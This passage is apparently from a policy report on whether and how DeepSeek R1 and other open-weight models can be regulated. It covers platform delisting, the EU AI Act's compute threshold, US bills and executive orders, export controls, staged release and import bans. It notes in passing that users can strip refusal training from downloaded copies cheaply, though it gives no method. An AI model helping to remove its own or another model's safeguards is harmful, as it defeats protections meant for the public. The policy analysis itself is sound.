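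Hugging Face would also have to decide what to do about models made from R1. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on the site were built on Chinese base models, according to a Stanford analysis summarised in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. A model's name doesn't always show which base model it uses. Rakuten AI 3.0 was launched as Japan's largest model, with some government funding, but people who inspected its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek-V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

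A site could block exact re-uploads by comparing cryptographic hashes, but anyone could get round this by changing a single weight. Hashes are more useful to honest users, who can use them to check whether somebody has swapped or altered a model file. DoorDash told the House committees that it does this.

Delisting a model makes the most sense soon after publication, when few people have the files, or for a version altered to be more dangerous than the original. Delisting R1 would mainly inconvenience people with no harmful plans.

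### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law that could apply to R1 itself. It covers companies outside the EU that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including by offering the model's files for download. DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy, but that argument would be weak under the Act.

The strictest duties fall on models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A standard estimate is

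operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is a rule of thumb: for each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for the V3 base model, which gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

This is about a third of the threshold. R1's further training also counts, but it would have had to use another 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as the base model, to reach the threshold. That is very unlikely, because DeepSeek put the further training at about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it reported for V3. The formula is approximate, but its estimate would have to be too low by a factor of three to change the result.

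R1 is below the threshold partly because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. If all 671 billion were active, the same formula would give 6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. The threshold measures computing effort, which is a rough guide to capability but not to refusals, so a model can fall on either side of it regardless of its safeguards.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The criteria include the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. R1's size and popularity would support designation, but the findings that it added no materially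 new national security risk would weigh against it.

Without designation, DeepSeek has few duties under the Act for R1. The Act exempts open-source models from two of the four basic requirements: technical documentation for the authorities, and information for companies that build on the model. R1 probably qualifies, since its weights and architecture are public and the MIT licence allows free use and modification. DeepSeek would still need a policy for complying with EU copyright law and a public summary of its training data. Stanford gave the company a zero for disclosing its main datasets.

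Designation would remove the exemption and require DeepSeek to test R1 against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Protecting it from theft would serve little purpose, because anyone can download the weights.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. DeepSeek has this extra time for R1 and R1-0528, which were released before the 2025 date, but not for V4, which was released after it.

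The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce the model's risks, and restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A recall order wouldn't delete private copies. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office, but it could put pressure on DeepSeek's service and on businesses that sell access to R1 in Europe.

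The Act would also do little about people who alter R1. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than anyone needs to remove a model's refusals.

### Proposals for the next release

None of these measures reaches private copies, so the more ambitious proposals apply before publication. In the United States, most existing pre-release measures are voluntary. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A September accord between President Trump and leading AI executives is also voluntary. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to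 fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Two pending bills come closer to mandatory testing. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July 2026, would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. By December, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte.

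R1 would probably have passed such a test if it measured dangerous capabilities, given Anthropic's results. A test of refusals might have delayed the release until DeepSeek gave R1 more safety training, which users could then have removed from their private copies. Capability tests therefore matter more for open-weight models, and are best run on a version whose refusals the testers have already removed.

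American law also has little power over a company that publishes files from Hangzhou. Clark proposed that CAISI test frontier models, particularly those from authoritarian countries, under confidential protocols "before widespread deployment". CAISI already has a mandate to evaluate Chinese models, but unless the developer hands over an open-weight model early, CAISI can't start testing it until the public can download it. CAISI published its results for R1 more than eight months after the release. Faster testing would still help hosts and companies decide whether to adopt the model.

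China's government could do more, since DeepSeek has to obey it. Homeland Security News Wire reports that a Chinese standards body has begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. But strict limits seem unlikely, because Chinese leaders want open models to spread abroad and President Xi Jinping has praised open-source AI without setting conditions.

A willing developer could look for problems before publishing a model's weights by staging access. It could first offer the model through an API, then give outside testers the weights in confidence, and publish them only if nothing alarming turned up. DeepSeek put R1 on its API and released the weights on the same day, which left no time to learn from API use before the weights were public.

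A developer can still withdraw a model if it has not released the weights. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw public access to both. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Whether or not the controls were justified, they worked because the models ran on servers that Anthropic could control. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the AI Kill Switch Act among that month's bills. The bill's requirement to be able to shut a system down relies on the same kind of control. If that requirement covered downloaded copies, no developer of open-weight models could comply.

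A ban on importing weights would be the most drastic option. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would have prohibited importing AI technology from China. Such a ban could force American hosts and model-sharing sites to drop R1, because the authorities can see what they offer. The ban would be very hard to enforce against individuals, who could download a compressed version from a foreign site or copy it from a disk. The House committees couldn't say how widely American companies use Chinese models, because companies that run them on their own machines leave no billing records with services like OpenRouter. Unless researchers were exempt, the ban would also stop those who obey the law from testing Chinese models.

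Chip controls affect what DeepSeek can train next, not the models it has already published. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. DeepSeek may also be awaiting addition to the US Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, according to MEXC's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), but that report relies on unnamed sources. These controls may slow the arrival of a more capable model, but they don't make that model more likely to refuse harmful requests.

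### The case for open weights and the reply

Restrictions on publishing weights would hinder useful work. Much of the research on R1, and every retrained version of it, required the weights. Outsiders can't study or retrain Claude or GPT-5 in the same way.

The Manhattan Institute argues that open weights also lower prices, because any company with servers can offer the model and the hosts have to compete. Open weights give users control over their data too. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* cites a January 2026 court order that made OpenAI hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case. A business that runs a model on its own hardware leaves no such archive with a provider. In a letter published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the two chairmen of the committees investigating Chinese models recognised that open weights can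 offer lower costs, more customisation and less reliance on a few suppliers.

Those who favor testing before release reply that a published model can't be recalled if it turns out to give real help with a biological weapon, while most of the benefits of open release, such as university research, would survive a delay of a few months. Supporters of open weights often accept some version of this argument. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American developers release capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. It acknowledges that few models may be both good enough to compete with China's and safe enough to publish.

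Restrictions on open models also work less well when only one country adopts them. If the United States delayed its own open models while Chinese companies kept publishing theirs, developers would use the Chinese ones, and the public would get about the same capability with weaker safeguards. This is a strong argument against restricting models that add little to what people can already download. The argument gets weaker as a new model offers more that people can't get elsewhere.

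R1 was an easy case by this standard, because there is little evidence that it gave people dangerous new abilities and its release helped many researchers and businesses. Governments would have better grounds to demand tests before the release of a more capable model such as GLM-5.2.

### What each measure reaches

The last two rows are proposals.

| Measure | Main ground | DeepSeek's app and API | Commercial hosts | Model-sharing sites | Private copies |
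|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | Data protection | Yes | No | No | No |
| South Korea's suspension | Data protection | New app downloads only | No | No | No |
| Early bans on government devices | Security, data leaks | For officials | Varies | No | No |
| US defence act, section 1532 | National security | For defence work | For defence work | No | On defence systems only |
| DHS order 2026-01 | Data transfer to China, security flaws | For civilian agencies | For agencies and their contractors | No | On agency systems only |
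| Delisting | The site's own rules | No | No | New downloads only | No |
| EU AI Act | Transparency, systemic risk | Yes | If they sell in the EU | DeepSeek's own uploads | No |
| Testing or staged access | Dangerous capabilities | Next model | Next model | Next model | Next model, before anyone has a copy |
| Ban on importing weights | National security | Possibly | Yes | Yes, within the country | Barely enforceable |
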